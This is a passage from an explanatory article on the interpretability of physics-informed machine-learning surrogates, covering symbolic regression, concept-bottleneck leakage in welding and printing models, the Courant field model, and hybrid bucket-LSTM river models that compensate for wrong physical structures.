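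Kappagantula and colleagues call the model interpretable by construction and guaranteed to conserve energy. The guarantee covers only the energy terms in the equation. Suppose the true efficiency is always 0.6, but 300 W also escapes into the table under the workpiece, a loss the equation omits. At 3,000 W the useful heat is 1,800 − 300 = 1,500 W, so the network learns an efficiency of 0.5. At 1,500 W it learns 0.4. The plot then shows efficiency rising with power, and an engineer could easily mistake the effect of the omitted heat loss for a property of the tool.

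Even so, a plot like this gives an expert something specific to question. Experimentalists spotted errors in two of the project's other models because the outputs were familiar quantities. One model predicted negative rotation rates for the tool. The other recommended a tool temperature above 1,400 °C to obtain grains of about 5 micrometres, although the steel melts at 1,375 °C. The team then added physical limits.

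### Short formulas

Symbolic regression goes further and replaces the network with a formula. The software tries combinations of variables, constants and operations such as multiplication and square roots, and looks for a formula that is short and accurate.

Kappagantula and colleagues used it to predict grain size and hardness from the tool's temperature, speed, force and position. For grain size, the formula, a conventional statistical model and a random forest all scored above 80% on the group's accuracy measure, with training data from only 11 processing conditions. All three also scored above 80% for hardness, and the random forest passed 95% when the location of each measurement on the plate was added as an input. In these tests the readable formula performed in the same range as a black box, but knowing only that both scored above 80% doesn't show which was more accurate.

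A short formula is easy to read but may still be wrong. Suppose the depth of a melted track, y, depends on laser energy, x, with both expressed as multiples of their normal values, and the records cover energies from 0.9 to 1.1. The formulas y = x² and y = 2x − 1 differ by at most 0.01 in that range, but at twice the normal energy, the first predicts four times the normal depth and the second predicts three times.

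A preference for short formulas can also favour the wrong cause. In the plant where operators always raised laser power and preheating together, y = 2a, y = 2b and y = a + b fitted the records equally well. A search that rewards brevity would tend to pick one of the first two, which include only one setting, without any physical reason for the choice. But an engineer who reads y = 2a can see that the model ignores preheating and can plan an experiment to test whether it matters.

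### Adding up a field from local pieces

*Courant* (Kumar, Bjorgaard and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, keeps a large network and makes its last step a sum. The model is designed for fields such as the velocity of a fluid. It compresses the input into a set of internal vectors, each tied to a point in space called an anchor. The predicted field is exactly the sum of a constant and one contribution from each anchor. In a simulated flow past a cylinder, some contributions followed the vortices behind the cylinder and one stayed at the cylinder's surface.

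The accuracy was mixed. These are average errors relative to the size of the field:

| Test | Courant | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal pump | 17% | 29% |
| Branched air duct | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| Flow past a cylinder | 17% | 13% |
| Stress in an elastic solid | 2.1% | 0.57% |
| Flow around an aerofoil | 1.4% | 0.19% |

The contributions add up exactly to the prediction, but each one has no fixed meaning because different contributions can produce the same prediction. Suppose two anchors have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, both carry a velocity of 5 m/s, and the constant is zero. Their contributions are 3.5 and 1.5 m/s. If another network lowered every anchor's velocity by 3 m/s and raised the constant by 3 m/s, the contributions would be 1.4 and 0.6 m/s. The prediction would be the same everywhere because the anchors' weights add up to 1 at every point. The anchors also exchange information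 before the final sum, so a contribution located at the pump's outlet can depend on conditions at the inlet.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for interpretability is "primarily qualitative and visual". Their one quantitative result is that the internal vectors oscillate at the frequency at which the cylinder sheds vortices. This is weak evidence of a special structure, because any network that predicts the vortices by advancing an internal state in time would need a similar oscillation. The frequency may be more useful as a warning that the model is becoming unreliable. It stayed within 20% of the correct value for about 300 seconds, three times the length of the training period, and then drifted, which a monitoring system could detect without knowing the true flow.

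### When a named step carries something else

A model that first predicts named quantities and then computes its output from them is often called a concept bottleneck. The later steps are supposed to use only those quantities. Leakage occurs when the first part of the model encodes extra information in a named value and the later part uses it. The value's label is then misleading, even if the final prediction is accurate.

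Suppose a printed part distorts by 0.001 mm for every degree Celsius of its peak temperature, plus 0.1 mm if the clamp is loose. A surrogate first predicts the temperature from the settings, which include the type of clamp, and then multiplies it by 0.001 to get the distortion. The second step doesn't take the clamp as an input. If a part reaches 800 °C in a loose clamp, the true distortion is 0.9 mm, but the surrogate predicts 0.8 mm even when it gets the temperature right.

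Training both steps together rewards the first one for exaggerating the temperature. If it adds s degrees for a loose clamp, the loss for such a part is

(0.1 − 0.001s)² + βs²

where β is the weight on errors in temperature. The best s depends on that weight:

| Weight on temperature errors | "Temperature" | Predicted distortion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 °C | 0.900 mm |
| 1 °C counts as much as 0.001 mm | 850 °C | 0.850 mm |
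| 1 °C counts as much as 0.01 mm | 801 °C | 0.801 mm |

Without a penalty, the predicted distortion is exact but the temperature is wrong by 100 degrees. A strong penalty nearly removes the leak but makes the distortion prediction worse. A more flexible second step could avoid this trade-off by using small temperature differences as a code. If the first step output 800.0 °C for a tight clamp and 800.4 °C for a loose one, the second could learn to add 0.1 mm whenever it received the extra 0.4 °C. A thermal camera would not reveal the problem, and a temperature field with thousands of values has far more room for such codes than a single number.

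An engineer can expose the leak by replacing the named value with a measurement. Changing the temperature from 800.4 °C to the measured 800.0 °C lowers the predicted distortion from 0.9 to 0.8 mm. The more accurate temperature makes the prediction worse, which should not normally happen if the second step uses the value only as a temperature.

One remedy is to train the steps separately. The first step learns to match measured temperatures, and the second learns from those measurements instead of the first step's output, so it isn't trained on the code. The final prediction may become less accurate, which would show that temperature alone does not determine distortion. In that case, the better repair is to give the second step the clamp as a separate input. If the missing influence cannot be named, the designer can add a separate correction and report its size, so users know how much of the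 prediction bypasses the named steps.

PNNL's two-step model has little room for leakage because its second step is a line fitted to measured ultrasonic readings. Its intermediate value is the quantity named by its label, although it isn't a cause. π-Net's intermediate steps lie on a plausible causal path, but its training never compares them with measurements, as in the first row of the table.

### Rivers that flow through the wrong buckets

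Hydrologists have directly tested whether a learned component respects the physical structure around it. Their traditional models represent a river basin as connected stores of snow, soil water and groundwater. *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology* (2025) lists interpretability and modest data needs among the strengths of these models, and their fixed structure among the weaknesses.

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, combined bucket models with an LSTM, a recurrent network that here reads a year of weather data. The network resets the bucket model's parameters each day, and the bucket model calculates the river's flow. The group trained the hybrids on British river basins and tested them on 669 basins over 11 years after the training period.

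They tried an established type of model with several stores, a single bucket, and a deliberately implausible structure they named "NonSense", which sent rain into the slow groundwater store first and into the soil last. The scores below are medians on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow.

| Structure | Fixed parameters | Parameters set by the network |
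|---|---|---|
| Established model | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Network alone, no buckets | – | 0.87 |

Combined with the network, the nonsensical structure beat the established model with fixed parameters in 60% of basins. A single bucket did slightly better than the established structure. None of the hybrids did better than the network used alone.

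This can happen with a single bucket whose outflow is the stored water divided by a parameter k. With 100 mm in store and k fixed at 20, 5 mm flows out on the first day and 4.75 mm on the next if no rain falls. If the river carried 2 mm and then 10 mm, a network could match both values exactly by setting k to 50 on the first day and 9.8 on the second. Both settings are within the range of 1 to 500 that the group allowed. The bucket still conserves water, but the network controls the timing of the outflow through k.

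Checking an internal quantity did not expose the bad structure. Soil moisture in the established hybrid, which was trained without soil data, had a median correlation of 0.86 with an independent estimate, but NonSense reached 0.85. The high correlation is therefore not good evidence of physical realism. Rain and evaporation drive soil moisture in every version, so almost any store that fills and empties with the weather will follow it. In earlier work, a simple probe on a network without buckets had reached 0.90.

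The physical structure did limit the models in one way. In 44 basins, the established hybrid did worse than always predicting the average flow, compared with 3 basins for the network alone. Most of the 44 were also among the worst basins for the bucket model with fixed parameters, which suggests faulty weather data. Because the hybrid conserves water, it cannot correct for rainfall records that are too low, as the network alone can.

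### How the network got round the structure

In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) used the entropy of the network's hidden activations to measure how much the network compensates for the buckets. This entropy is high when the activations vary widely over time. If the buckets describe the basin well, the network should need to compensate little and its entropy should be low.

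The idea worked on artificial data from a known bucket model. When the hybrid had the correct structure, the network kept the parameters almost constant and recovered their true values. When the structure had one unnecessary parameter, the network set that parameter to zero. With wrong structures, the network varied the parameters continually but predicted practically as well, so the wrong structures could be identified from the parameters' behaviour but not from prediction accuracy.

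On real rivers, the network without buckets had the lowest entropy in 91% of basins, so adding buckets usually made the network's task harder. In one basin, the group traced how the network had overridden the NonSense structure. Water overflows from the soil store when it exceeds the store's capacity. The network kept adjusting that capacity to match the water already there, so new water ran straight through. It also made the groundwater store almost inactive. The model still had three stores in sequence on paper, but its behavior was close to that of a single bucket with a delay.

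In the same basin, the network also stopped using the established model's groundwater store. The predicted flow looked much like that of the fixed-parameter version, so an engineer comparing only the outputs would have missed the change.

Low entropy doesn't prove that the physics is good either. NonSense had the lowest typical entropy of the three hybrids, apparently because it was the easiest to bypass. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the parameters over time as well as calculating the entropy.

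Other results are more favorable to physical structure. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025), hybrids performed much like the LSTM in most cases but had slightly lower errors in the most extreme floods. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) reports a process-based model that matches the accuracy of deep learning on three continents. If that result holds widely, hydrologists may not need a network that can override the named steps.

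### From rivers to welds

The comparison matters for manufacturing because π-Net has the same basic design, in which a network sets the coefficients of a fixed physical formula for each case and training checks only the final output. Good predictions of bead area therefore do not establish that heat and melting rate play the roles the equations give them. The problem in the soil-moisture result could also arise in factories. If a surrogate's internal temperature rises and falls with laser power, it will correlate with the real temperature even in a badly structured model, so engineers need to compare that correlation with the one from a model whose structure is deliberately wrong.

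Compensation could also be a smaller problem in a factory. The river models had up to about four million daily records from which to learn it, while π-Net had 60 welds. Engineers know the equation for heat conduction in steel much better than hydrologists know how water is distributed under a hillside. Engineers can also change one setting at a time or put a thermocouple in the part, whereas hydrologists cannot repeat a storm with different soil. The river studies show that compensation can happen, but not how often it happens in manufacturing models.

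The limits on the coefficients also affect how much the encoder can change the prediction. If π₄ could vary fourfold and π₅ twofold, the encoder could change the predicted bead area by a factor of four without any change in the settings. Narrow limits would make the possible change much smaller, but Dhalpe and colleagues do not list the limits they used.

A welding version of the NonSense test would require no new welds. The correct equations divide by travel speed, so a faster torch leaves a smaller bead. A deliberately wrong version would multiply by travel speed instead. If the travel speeds in the data span a factor of two, the encoder would have to vary π₅ by a factor of four to compensate. If R² stayed near 0.86, the physical structure could not be the reason for the model's accuracy. If R² collapsed, the equations would be restricting the model, at least in how it uses travel speed.
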